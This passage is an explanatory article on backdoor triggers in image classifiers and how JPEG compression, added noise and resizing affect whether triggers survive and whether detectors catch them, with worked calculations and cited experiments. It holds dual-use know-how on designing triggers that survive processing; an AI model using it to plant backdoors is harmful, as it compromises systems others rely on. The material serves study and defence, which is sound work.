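# Robustness of image backdoor triggers and backdoor detectors to compression, noise and resizing

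## Backdoors, detectors and the points at which images are processed

An image classifier is a trained model that labels pictures, for example as "stop sign" or "cat". A backdoor is behaviour hidden in the model that appears only when a picture has a trigger, a pattern or change that an attacker chose in advance. The model works as its owner expects on every other picture, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the most common form, a *backdoor poisoning attack*, as one that makes a model perform a behaviour of the adversary's choosing when an input follows a particular pattern.

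Images usually change before they reach a model. Cameras add noise, websites compress files, and most classifiers accept only one image size, so other images must be resized. Preprocessing means any such change made before a model or detector receives the image. It can destroy a trigger or leave it intact. A triggered image is one that carries a trigger, even if the trigger no longer works. A trigger is active if it still produces the attacker's chosen output after preprocessing.

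"Compression" here means lossy compression of image files, as in JPEG, which discards detail to save space. Machine-learning papers also use the word for shrinking a model and for dropping some of a vision-language model's visual tokens (the pieces it divides an image into), which are separate subjects with their own backdoor literature.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the two routes that still matter most. One is poisoned training data. The attacker takes a small number of training images, puts the trigger on them, changes their labels to a target label, and returns them to the pile. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its total error over everything in the pile:

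total error = error on the *n* clean images + error on the *m* poisoned images

The model learns its intended task from the clean images. In the poisoned images, only the trigger reliably predicts the label, so the model also learns to associate the trigger with that label. The poisoning rate, *m*/*n*, can be tiny. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that needed around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, and no knowledge of the model being trained.

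The other route is a tampered model. Training is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a pretrained model and adapt it. A malicious supplier can build in a backdoor. The user will probably check the model's accuracy on held-back images, and it will pass because none of them contains the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and third-party models it relies on. The concern now extends to pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into numbers for larger systems to use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, note that users often do not know where their encoder came from.

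The robustness of a backdoor depends partly on how the attacker plants it. An attacker who supplies the whole model controls its training, and can train it to respond to compressed triggers as well as unaltered ones. An attacker who only slips images into a dataset relies on the trigger surviving whatever processing the victim applies.

### One triggered image, from attacker to prediction

Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a sticker is on it. Suppose an attacker uses that backdoor by putting a yellow note on a stop sign and photographing it. His phone saves the photograph as a JPEG, and he uploads it to a website, which shrinks it and compresses it again. The system that runs the classifier decodes the file and resizes the picture to the model's input size. If the operator has installed a detector, it examines the picture at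 about this stage, before the model returns "speed limit".

Nearly every one of those steps changed the pixels, and the attack worked only because the trigger that reached the model still looked enough like the one it had learned. A yellow square on a red sign is an easy case, but many later triggers are much fainter.

### The triggers that recur

BadNets has become the name for the simplest trigger, a small visible patch such as a white square in one corner. Chen and colleagues introduced the blended trigger, a whole second picture or pattern mixed into the image at low opacity. Both types use the same pattern in every triggered image.

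*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warp as its trigger. The warp shifts existing pixels by small amounts, which people are bad at noticing, and adds nothing to the picture. The warp is fixed, but the changes it makes to pixel values depend on the picture.

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduces FTrojan, a frequency trigger. Any image can be rewritten as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and FTrojan strengthens a few of the medium and fine ones. This adds a very faint texture to the entire image. The texture is in the colour information because human eyes are less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

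*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses colour quantisation, which rounds colours to a smaller palette. The attack's default setting of five bits reduces the usual 256 levels per colour channel to 32. Dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, hides the banding that would otherwise reveal the quantisation.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SSBA, also called ISSBA. A neural network hides the same short string of text in each picture as invisible noise. The noise differs from picture to picture, so a defender who compares triggered images finds no common pattern to extract.

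Clean-label poisoning is often listed beside these, although it describes the labels and not the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, divides attacks into dirty-label ones, in which the attacker relabels the poisoned images, and clean-label ones, in which every label stays correct. In a clean-label attack, only training images that belong to the target class carry the trigger, so a person checking the dataset finds nothing mislabelled. However, a model can recognise a picture of a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, addressed this by first altering the poisoned images slightly to make them hard to classify. Compression can damage both the trigger and the alteration that made the model learn it.

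### What a detector examines

Detectors differ in what they take as input, and this decides whether image processing can affect them at all.

Some detectors examine a training set before training, looking for images that stand out from others with the same label, for example by clustering a network's internal representations of them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that such methods work better when the poisoned share is fairly large.

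Other detectors examine a finished model, and Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of doing this. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running any image through it. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would push the model towards one label. Because weight analysis doesn't use incoming images, a website that compresses them cannot affect it.

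Input-level detectors check single images while the model is in use, and are the detectors most exposed to preprocessing. An early example, STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), overlays various other pictures on the incoming one and measures how much the model's answers vary. The answers vary widely for an ordinary picture, while a strong trigger keeps them the same. STRIP can therefore detect only triggers that still work. If compression has already disabled the trigger, the model responds to the picture as it would to any other, and STRIP does not flag it.

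Purification is a related defence that alters every image to disable any trigger it may contain, without first checking for one. Because purification flags nothing, it has no detection rate, and testers have to judge it by its effect on the model's outputs.

### The measures, with a made-up example

Suppose a classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign has a backdoor with the target label "speed limit". The test set has 100 pictures of each kind of sign.

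Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on pictures without a trigger. If it labels 940 of the 1,000 correctly, clean accuracy is 94%.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose that answer is "speed limit" and 100 of the 1,000 test pictures really show speed limits. The tester puts the trigger on the other 900, and if 855 come back as "speed limit", ASR is 95%. Turner and colleagues define ASR this way, excluding pictures that already belong to the target class. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give a formula that divides by the whole triggered test set. The difference is negligible while the trigger works but matters once it stops working. If the trigger has no effect and the model is otherwise perfect, ASR is 0% under the first definition but 10% under the second, which counts the 100 real speed limits as successes.

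A detector can give each image a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images it flags, so flagging 810 of 900 gives a TPR of 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags by mistake, so flagging 50 of 1,000 gives an FPR of 5%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the triggered image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

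AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can be high even when a detector in use would perform poorly. Suppose compression raises all five scores by 0.3. The ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.7, which flagged none of the three clean pictures before, now flags one.

A fall in TPR can mislead in the other direction, by making a working detector look broken. Suppose a tester compresses the 900 triggered pictures, and the model then classifies only 270 of them as "speed limit" while the detector flags 315. ASR has fallen to 30% and TPR to 35%. But if 243 of the 315 flagged pictures are among the 270 whose trigger is still active, the detector is catching 90% of the triggers that work, as it did before compression. The tester can't see this from TPR alone and needs to know which pictures still have an active trigger.

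### Three places where processing happens

Write *x* for a picture, T(*x*) for the same picture with the trigger on it, C for some processing and *f* for the model.

Images can be processed before training. Datasets are stored and shared as compressed files, and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) studies how compression affects a poisoned dataset. The model trains on C(T(*x*)) instead of T(*x*), and if too little of the trigger remains, it does not learn the backdoor. Turner and colleagues point out that the random crops and flips routinely applied by training code may also obscure a trigger added beforehand.

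Processing can also occur between the sender and the deployed model. The backdoor already exists and the weights are fixed, so the relevant output is *f*(C(T(*x*))). *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies this case and reports a separate ASR for compressed triggered images.

C depends on the channel, and the sender may not know what it includes. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) summarises earlier measurements of Facebook, which converted the format, resized images above 2,048 pixels, applied an enhancement filter, and saved the results as JPEGs at a quality that varied with the image. Such findings date quickly. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a study of data hidden in images, reports tests with ten images on each of several platforms, some of which now compress weakly or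 almost without loss. A test at one fixed JPEG setting therefore represents only one possible channel, and perhaps not a common one.

The remaining place where images are processed is inside the defence, either to purify them or to detect backdoors by damaging a picture on purpose and seeing how the model reacts. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply 15 kinds of corruption at increasing severity and record when the model's answer changes. Huang and colleagues instead mask more and more of the picture. The defender chooses C, knows its settings, and still has the picture as it arrived, so the defence can compare *f*(T(*x*)) with *f*(C(T(*x*))).

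A number measured at one of these points usually should not be applied to another. Compressing images before training changes the model itself. A trigger might still work when a finished model receives it as a JPEG, yet be too weak after the same JPEG step for a new model to learn. The reverse can also happen, because a model trained on compressed triggered images may learn the compressed version of the pattern and then respond well to compressed inputs. Measuring ASR on images compressed in transit does not show whether a new model will learn the trigger from compressed training images.

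If JPEG compression disables a trigger before the image reaches the model, the attack fails. When a detector applies the compression itself, a change in the prediction from "speed limit" to "stop sign" is evidence of a trigger. A trigger that survives all processing helps the attacker in transit, but it may be easier to detect with a method like STRIP, which flags inputs whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are perturbed.

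An image can also be processed at more than one of these points. A detector on a live service receives C(T(*x*)), which the channel has already processed, and then applies its own processing D. It therefore measures *f*(D(C(T(*x*)))), but its designers may have set the threshold on images that had never been through C.

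## How JPEG, added noise and resizing change a trigger

Whether a trigger still works after processing depends on the trained model, so it has to be tested. It is easier to find out how much of the trigger remains in the pixels, because JPEG, added noise and resizing are fairly simple calculations. For a simple pattern, one can do them on paper.

### JPEG, step by step

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines JPEG in *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992). The standard leaves many settings open, and programs often take theirs from a code library. The examples below use the defaults from Lane, Vollbeding and colleagues' *jcparam.c*, a file in the libjpeg-turbo library.

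The JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one luminance (brightness) value and two chrominance (colour) values. Luminance is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, so a trigger that adds 10 to the blue channel alone raises luminance by about 1. Most of that trigger goes into the chrominance channels, where JPEG discards more information.

In the next step, chroma subsampling, libjpeg-turbo by default halves the width and height of the chrominance channels by averaging each 2 by 2 square of pixels. A colour pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel averages to zero, however strong it is. Raising the quality factor doesn't preserve the pattern unless the program also turns subsampling off.

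The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, starting at the top left corner, and subtracts 128 from every value to centre them on zero. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. If s(y,x) is the value in row y and column x, the coefficient for vertical frequency v and horizontal frequency u is

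S(v,u) = ¼ · C(v) · C(u) · Σ s(y,x) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 positions. C is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 for every other frequency. S(0,0) measures the overall level of the block, and S(7,7) measures the finest pattern, which changes sign at every pixel in both directions.

The luminance channel has lost almost nothing up to this point. It loses much more when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, reverses the DCT, adds 128 and clips the results to the range 0 to 255, but it cannot recover what the rounding removed.

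This is the ITU's example table for luminance. The steps are mostly larger for finer patterns, which people see less well.

| v \ u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
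| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The chrominance table is harsher. It starts at 17, and the step is 99 wherever u or v is 4 or more.

The quality factor Q scales both tables. Lane and colleagues use them unchanged at quality 50. They multiply every step by (200 − 2Q) per cent above 50 and by 5000/Q per cent below it, with a minimum step of 1 and normally a maximum of 255. A step of 99 becomes 50 at quality 75, the library's default, and 20 at quality 90. Even at quality 100, where every step is 1, JPEG still rounds the coefficients. According to the ITU, halving the steps in the example table usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. Quality 75 roughly halves them, so it can remove a faint trigger even when a viewer sees almost no change in the picture.

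These numbers hold only for encoders that use the same quantisation tables. One Rust JPEG encoder, whose code is on docs.rs, offers the standard tables, a flat one and several tuned to measures of visual quality. Two encoders at "quality 75" may therefore round quite differently. A standard JPEG file contains its quantisation tables, so a tester can read the actual step sizes from it.

### Which patterns survive the rounding

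A checkerboard of single pixels added to a flat grey area makes the pixels alternately *a* grey levels lighter and *a* darker, where a grey level is one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. The formula puts 6.57*a* into S(7,7) and spreads the rest thinly over other coefficients. At quality 50 the step for S(7,7) is 99, so that coefficient rounds to zero unless 6.57*a* exceeds 49.5, meaning *a* is above about 7.5. The other coefficients round to zero unless *a* is about 20 or more. A checkerboard with *a* = 7 therefore comes back as flat grey.

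At 8 grey levels the coefficient is 52.5, which rounds up to one full step and decodes as 99. The decoded pattern is stronger than the original and has a different shape, with about 24 grey levels at the centre of each block and about 1 at the corners. A model trained on the even checkerboard may or may not respond to this version.

By the same calculation, a checkerboard of 2 by 2 pixel squares aligned with the block's edges adds 4.72*a* to S(3,3). A solid patch that fills a block and brightens it by *a* adds 8*a* to S(0,0) and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

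| Pattern on flat grey | Largest coefficient | Step at quality 50 / 75 / 90 | Smallest *a* that survives at quality 50 / 75 / 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 6.57*a* | 99 / 50 / 20 | 7.5 / 3.8 / 1.5 |
| Two-pixel checkerboard | 4.72*a* | 29 / 15 / 6 | 3.1 / 1.6 / 0.6 |
| Solid patch | 8*a* | 16 / 8 / 3 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 0.2 |

All three patterns change the 64 pixels by the same amount. The two-pixel checkerboard has a smaller largest coefficient than the one-pixel checkerboard, but it survives at less than half the amplitude the one-pixel checkerboard needs, because the quantization step for that coefficient is much smaller. The solid patch benefits from a small step and from having the whole pattern in a single coefficient. A white patch on mid-grey has an *a* of about 127, far above any threshold in the table.

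A trigger's position also affects whether it survives compression. If the two-pixel checkerboard moves one pixel right and one down, all of it falls into S(4,4), which has a step of 68, and the threshold at quality 50 rises from 3.1 to about 4.3 grey levels. A trigger that survives in one copy of a picture can therefore fail in a copy cropped by a single pixel.

Real patches rarely fill a block exactly. If a white 4 by 4 patch covers one quarter of a mid-grey block, S(0,0) is 254 and S(7,7) is only about 8. At quality 50, the step is 16 for S(0,0) and 99 for S(7,7), so S(7,7) rounds to zero. The patch's edges blur a little, but a bright square remains in the same place.

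### The picture under the trigger

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that the DCT is linear. When a trigger is added to a picture that is not flat grey, the trigger's coefficients therefore add to the picture's, and the encoder rounds the sum.

Suppose a one-pixel checkerboard with an *a* of 4 adds 26 to S(7,7) at quality 50. If the picture's own value is zero, the total of 26 rounds to zero and the trigger is lost. If the picture's value is 40, it would round to zero by itself, but the total of 66 rounds up to 99, so the trigger survives despite being well below the threshold. A checkerboard with an *a* of 8 grey levels adds about 53, which is above the threshold, but if the picture's value is −20, the total of 33 rounds to zero and the trigger is lost.

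The thresholds are therefore a guide, and they are more reliable for fine patterns than for coarse ones. In natural images, strength falls off roughly with the square of the frequency, so the finest coefficients in a smooth area such as sky are close to zero and the flat-grey calculation applies fairly well. Coarse coefficients vary by many steps from block to block, as do the finer ones in a busy texture such as grass. A faint trigger then pushes the coefficients in some blocks over a rounding boundary and leaves those in others unchanged. Averaged over many blocks, the trigger keeps about its original strength, with some added rounding error.

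### How much a trigger depends on fine detail

Zeng and colleagues compared the frequencies in clean images with those in images carrying well-known triggers, including the white square and the blended picture. All the triggers they tested added strong high frequencies. A patch adds them through its sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels differ more than usual.

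JPEG does not necessarily disable a trigger that contains high frequencies. The white patch contains them, but it also strongly changes the low-frequency coefficients. Compression can therefore remove the fine detail that a frequency-based detector looks for and leave the bright square that activates the backdoor.

Fainter triggers are easier to destroy. When Li and colleagues removed the high frequencies from triggered test images, attack success fell sharply for many of the invisible triggers. In *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, Das (2017) had made a related argument about adversarial examples, which are small changes computed to fool a model, with or without a backdoor. He reasoned that because JPEG discards what people barely see, it should discard changes designed to be invisible. The same reasoning applies to triggers that are both faint and finely detailed.

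A faint trigger doesn't have to consist of fine detail, however. Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger by repeatedly filtering out the high frequencies, and a model learned it with a 97.25% success rate on uncompressed images. Triggers made by blurring random patches and photographs averaged only 75.54%, so smoothness lowers the success rate unless the attacker optimises the pattern. By the calculation above, a smooth trigger should survive JPEG compression at a much lower amplitude than a finely detailed one.

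### JPEG2000, WebP and learned codecs

The checkerboard thresholds belong to JPEG alone, although other lossy formats also tend to sacrifice faint, fine detail.

JPEG2000 replaces the DCT with wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several scales. TV Technology's *JPEG 2000 image compression* explains that it transforms the whole frame at once, so a trigger's position relative to an 8 by 8 grid no longer matters. The transform sorts the picture into bands of coarser and finer detail, and the encoder then quantises each band separately, moving values closer to zero or all the way there, according to WhyDoMath's teaching page *Image Compression*. The format codes the results by bit planes, meaning one binary digit of many values at a time, according to a tutorial by Adams (2002). An encoder can cut this stream short to reach a target file size, so whether a faint trigger survives may depend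 on how much detail the rest of the picture contains.

WebP is closer to JPEG, but web.dev's *Image formats* gives its blocks as 16 by 16 pixels for luminance and 8 by 8 for chrominance, both split further into 4 by 4. The encoder predicts each block from its neighbours and stores only the difference. Google's *Compression Techniques* describes one mode that copies the row above into every row of the block, and another that fills the block with the average of the pixels above and to the left. These modes predict the inside of a white patch well but a faint texture poorly, so the texture ends up in the difference, where rounding can remove it. WebP also varies the rounding across the picture, so the same texture may survive in only some areas.

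Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with neural networks. One network turns the picture into a set of numbers, a quantiser rounds them, and another network rebuilds the picture. Which details survive depends on what the networks learned to preserve. A tester has to run the codec to find out, because there is no published table of quantisation steps to consult.

Settings don't transfer between formats either. In Pillow, the Python image library that Xue and colleagues used, a lower number means more loss for JPEG and WebP but less loss for JPEG2000.

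### Added noise

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Unlike JPEG, it affects coarse and fine patterns equally.

Suppose someone knows the trigger's pattern and wants to find out whether it is in a noisy picture. They can multiply each pixel by +1 where the trigger brightens it and by −1 where the trigger darkens it, then add up the results. Over *n* pixels, a trigger of amplitude *a* contributes *an* to the total. The noise partly cancels itself out, and its contribution has a standard deviation of only σ√*n*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

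*an* / (σ√*n*) = *a*√*n* / σ

No other weighted sum of the pixels gives a higher ratio. If the trigger changes some pixels more than others, *a*√*n* becomes the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A white 3 by 3 patch on mid-grey, with an *a* of 127 and noise of σ = 20, has a ratio of 127 × 3 / 20, or about 19. A checkerboard with an *a* of only 2 grey levels, covering all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture, has a ratio of 2 × 32 / 20, or 3.2. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, about 5% of pictures with the trigger and 5% of those without it are misjudged at a ratio of 3.2, and almost none are at 19. A faint trigger can thus make up for its low amplitude by covering many pixels, and it can cover more of them in a larger picture.

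This ratio does not depend on the size of the squares. But on flat grey at quality 50, JPEG erases a one-pixel checkerboard of 4 grey levels and lets part of a two-pixel checkerboard of 4 grey levels through. Resistance to JPEG is therefore weak evidence of resistance to noise.

A network may fall well short of the best possible ratio. The formula ignores the picture under the trigger, which acts as further noise unless the network can separate the two. Training also doesn't require the network to add up the whole pattern. If a few strong features in one corner were enough to predict the target label, the network may rely on those, and then *n* is the number of pixels in that corner. Many image networks process small neighbourhoods first and suppress weak responses before combining them, which discards evidence that a sum over the whole picture would include. The trigger must also outweigh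 the evidence for the picture's true class, and noise changes that evidence too.

The formula also assumes a fixed pattern of pixel changes, so it does not apply directly to WaNet, BppAttack or SSBA.

Noise added before JPEG compression can help a trigger survive it. The DCT turns pixel noise of standard deviation σ into noise of the same size in every coefficient. At quality 90, a one-pixel checkerboard of 1 grey level has a coefficient of 6.57, which is less than half the quantization step of 20, so on flat grey it rounds to zero in every block. If noise of σ = 10 is added first, some blocks round up and others round down, and the trigger makes rounding up slightly more likely. Averaged over many blocks, nearly all of the trigger's strength survives, although with a good deal of noise.

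### Resizing

Shrinking an image replaces several pixels with one, and the effect on a trigger depends on how the software computes the new value. If it halves the width and height by averaging 2 by 2 squares, a one-pixel checkerboard trigger averages to exactly zero, whatever its amplitude. A two-pixel checkerboard becomes a one-pixel checkerboard at full strength if its squares line up with the averaged squares, but averages to zero if it is shifted one pixel to the side.

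Nearest-neighbour resizing copies each output pixel from a single input pixel and ignores the others. When it shrinks an image with a one-pixel checkerboard trigger, it might keep only the lighter pixels, which turns the pattern into a uniform brightening. A reader therefore needs to know the resizing method as well as the new size.

A patch usually survives resizing, but its size and position change. When a 256 by 256 picture shrinks to 224 by 224, a 24 by 24 patch becomes 21 by 21 and its distance from the top left corner shrinks in proportion. This matters little to a network that tolerates shifts. Small patches are distorted more. If a 64 by 64 picture has a white 3 by 3 patch in its bottom right corner, halving the width and height by averaging leaves one pixel with the full change, two with half of it and one with a quarter. A model that learned a sharp 3 by 3 square then receives a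 blurred 2 by 2 one. Some systems also crop the picture after resizing it, which can remove a corner patch entirely.

Enlarging discards little, but it makes every pattern coarser than the one the model learned, and most methods soften its edges.

The order of resizing and compression can determine whether a trigger survives. For example, a two-pixel checkerboard with an amplitude of 5 grey levels, on flat grey and aligned with the JPEG blocks, survives if a website compresses the picture at quality 50 and a classifier then halves its width and height by averaging. The amplitude is above the two-pixel JPEG threshold of 3.1, and the classifier receives a distorted one-pixel checkerboard with an average strength of about 3.4 grey levels. If the website instead halves the picture first and then compresses it at the same quality, JPEG erases the pattern, because the checkerboard has shrunk to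 single pixels and its amplitude, still 5, is below the one-pixel threshold of 7.5. Tests therefore have to apply these operations in the same order as the real system.

### Predicted effects by type of trigger

The table uses these mechanisms to predict how processing affects the common triggers; none of its entries were measured. The predictions assume JPEG at quality 50 to 75 with default subsampling, noise with a σ of 10 to 20, and shrinking to half size by averaging. They also assume a finished model that learned its trigger from unprocessed images, since an attacker who trains the model on processed triggers can make most of the predictions wrong. One predicted comparison has some support. Li and colleagues found that WaNet lost less of its success than FTrojan or BppAttack when the training sets were compressed.

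| Trigger | JPEG (predicted) | Added noise (predicted) | Shrinking (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch (BadNets) | Survives with softer edges | Survives | Large patches survive; patches of a few pixels weaken |
| Blended picture | Mostly survives if the added picture is coarse; a fine random pattern weakens | Mostly survives, because it covers many pixels | Coarse parts survive and fine parts fade |
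| Smooth faint pattern | Survives | Depends on amplitude and area | Survives |
| Warp (WaNet) | Partly survives; larger shifts remain, but fine changes at edges fade | Partly survives; noise hides small shifts | Weakens as the shifts shrink to fractions of a pixel |
| Frequency pattern in colour (FTrojan) | Mostly fails, because subsampling and large chrominance steps remove it | Weakens, because its amplitude is low | Finest waves fail; medium ones partly survive |
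| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | Mostly fails, because decoding brings back colours outside the reduced palette | Mostly fails once σ exceeds the rounding error of about 4 levels | Mostly fails, because averaging creates new colours |
| Hidden text as noise (SSBA) | Weakens, unless the network that hides the text learned to withstand compression | Weakens, with the same exception for noise | Weakens, with the same exception for resizing |

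## Measuring whether a trigger still works on processed images

Testing the predictions in the last table requires a model that has already learned its trigger from unprocessed images. The model's weights stay fixed, so any change in results comes from the processing.

### The procedure

1. Choose the processing and record every setting. For JPEG, these are the encoder, the quality factor and the chroma subsampling. For noise, they are the standard deviation σ and the pixel scale, because a σ of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 20 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the real system also resizes images, apply the operations in the same order.
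2. Take test images that do not belong to the target class. Make two copies of each and put the trigger on one of them.
3. Process both copies identically. Save compressed images as files and reopen them. After adding noise, round the pixels to whole numbers and clip them to the range 0 to 255, as an ordinary image file would.
4. Run both copies through the backdoored model. Run them also through a clean model with the same design and training data but no poisoned images.
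5. Repeat this at several strengths, including no processing at all.
6. Plot ASR against strength, with clean accuracy on the same chart. Clean accuracy can use the whole test set, including the target class.

Quality factors of 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 are a sensible set with libjpeg-turbo's tables. They multiply the standard quantisation steps by 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, so each setting is at least twice as coarse as the one before. Evenly spaced quality factors would cover that range unevenly.

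The chart should include clean accuracy because ASR can fall for two reasons. If ASR drops from 95% to 10% while clean accuracy stays near 94%, the processing has disabled the trigger and left the images usable. If both fall sharply, the model can no longer recognise most images, and the processing would be a poor defence.

### Why the test needs controls

ASR can also stay high when the trigger has little effect, because heavy distortion causes errors, and many of them may happen to fall in the target class. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier labels 35% of triggered pictures "speed limit" at quality 10. If it also labels 30% of those pictures "speed limit" at the same quality without the trigger, the trigger accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

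Testing a clean model shows whether the distortion, or the trigger pattern itself, would push any similar model towards the target class, but it cannot detect a bias that the poisoning created. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, came across such a bias in a face-recognition model that another group had backdoored with a square trigger. They ran the original clean model and the backdoored one on 2,622 trigger-free photographs, and sorted the photographs by whether the trigger's usual position would overlap the face.

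In the photographs with no overlap, the faces tended to be small. The clean model identified only 54% of them correctly, but it never mistook anyone for the target person. The backdoored model labelled 32% of the same photographs as the target person. In the other two groups, where the clean model was at least 97% accurate, the backdoored model labelled only 3% and 6% as the target person.

The effect was larger in a second model, which estimated age from faces. Before poisoning, the model was only about 55% accurate. After poisoning, nearly all of its errors were predictions of the target age group. The measured "attack success" never fell below 40%, even when Pasquini and Böhme removed the trigger completely.

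In both cases, poisoning seems to have made the model default to the target label on images that are hard to classify. Compression and noise make more images hard to classify, so this false success could increase as quality drops and be mistaken for evidence that the trigger still works. A tester can detect this by checking the backdoored model's output on clean copies processed in the same way.

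Because the two copies come from the same image, the tester can also count the images that get the target label only with the trigger. This count estimates the trigger's effect better than raw ASR, and the paired results show which images have a trigger that still works.

Small differences between points on the curve may be due to chance. With 900 pictures and an ASR near 50%, sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. Retraining the model with a different random seed can change the result further, so a careful test uses several models.

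### Three triggers at JPEG quality 50

Xue and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022. They used ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The target class was "dog", and 8% of the training images were poisoned.

Xue and colleagues compared a random-noise pattern, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN patch, which attackers compute from a trained network to strongly activate chosen neurons. The models learned these triggers from uncompressed images. The researchers then compressed the triggered test images with JPEG and WebP at quality 50 and with JPEG2000 at a Pillow setting of 30.

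| Trigger | ASR, uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern | 100.00% | 6.63% | 6.20% | 3.97% |
| "TEST" logo | 99.84% | 85.58% | 86.29% | 86.79% |
| Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 100.00% | 54.73% | 79.78% | 75.38% |

All three triggers worked almost perfectly before compression, so their uncompressed ASR did not predict how well they would work after it. JPEG's rounding of coefficients probably explains most of how they ranked afterward.

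Random noise spreads its strength evenly over all 64 DCT coefficients of a block. At JPEG quality 50, 38 of the 64 luminance quantization steps are larger than 50. If the noise has a σ of 10 grey levels, its coefficients are typically around 10, well under half of those steps, so in smooth areas JPEG rounds them to zero and erases most of the pattern. The low-frequency coefficients have smaller steps and partly survive, but they hold a minority of the pattern and overlap with the picture's own low-frequency content. A 32 by 32 pixel picture also has only 16 luminance blocks, so little of the pattern survives for the model to combine across blocks.

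A logo's strokes are solid and contrast with the background, so much of their signal is in the low-frequency coefficients that JPEG preserves. Compression still blurs their edges, and the letters are only a few pixels wide on such small images, which may explain the 14 points that the logo lost.

The results for the optimised patch are harder to explain. It too is a strong, localised pattern, but it works through particular colours and textures that suit the network. Compression probably alters some of those details while leaving the patch recognisable, so the trigger still works on some pictures but fails on others. The patch is also the only trigger for which the format mattered much. This does not show that JPEG is the harshest format in general, because the settings of different formats are not comparable. Picture size also matters, as the same kind of patch lost very little effectiveness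 on larger face images.

An ASR of 6.63% suggests that the trigger may no longer work. The classifier was about 84% accurate on uncompressed images, so it would have mistaken some cats and horses for dogs even without the trigger. Xue and colleagues report clean accuracy only for uncompressed images and give no clean-model figure for compressed ones, so their results cannot separate a small remaining effect of the trigger from ordinary mistakes. The large differences between triggers are not in doubt.

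### Physical objects and large patches

If solid, high-contrast patterns survive best, real objects should work very well as triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* with seven wearable triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without these objects, in varied indoor and outdoor settings, and used them to fine-tune three face-recognition networks. They poisoned a quarter of the training images.

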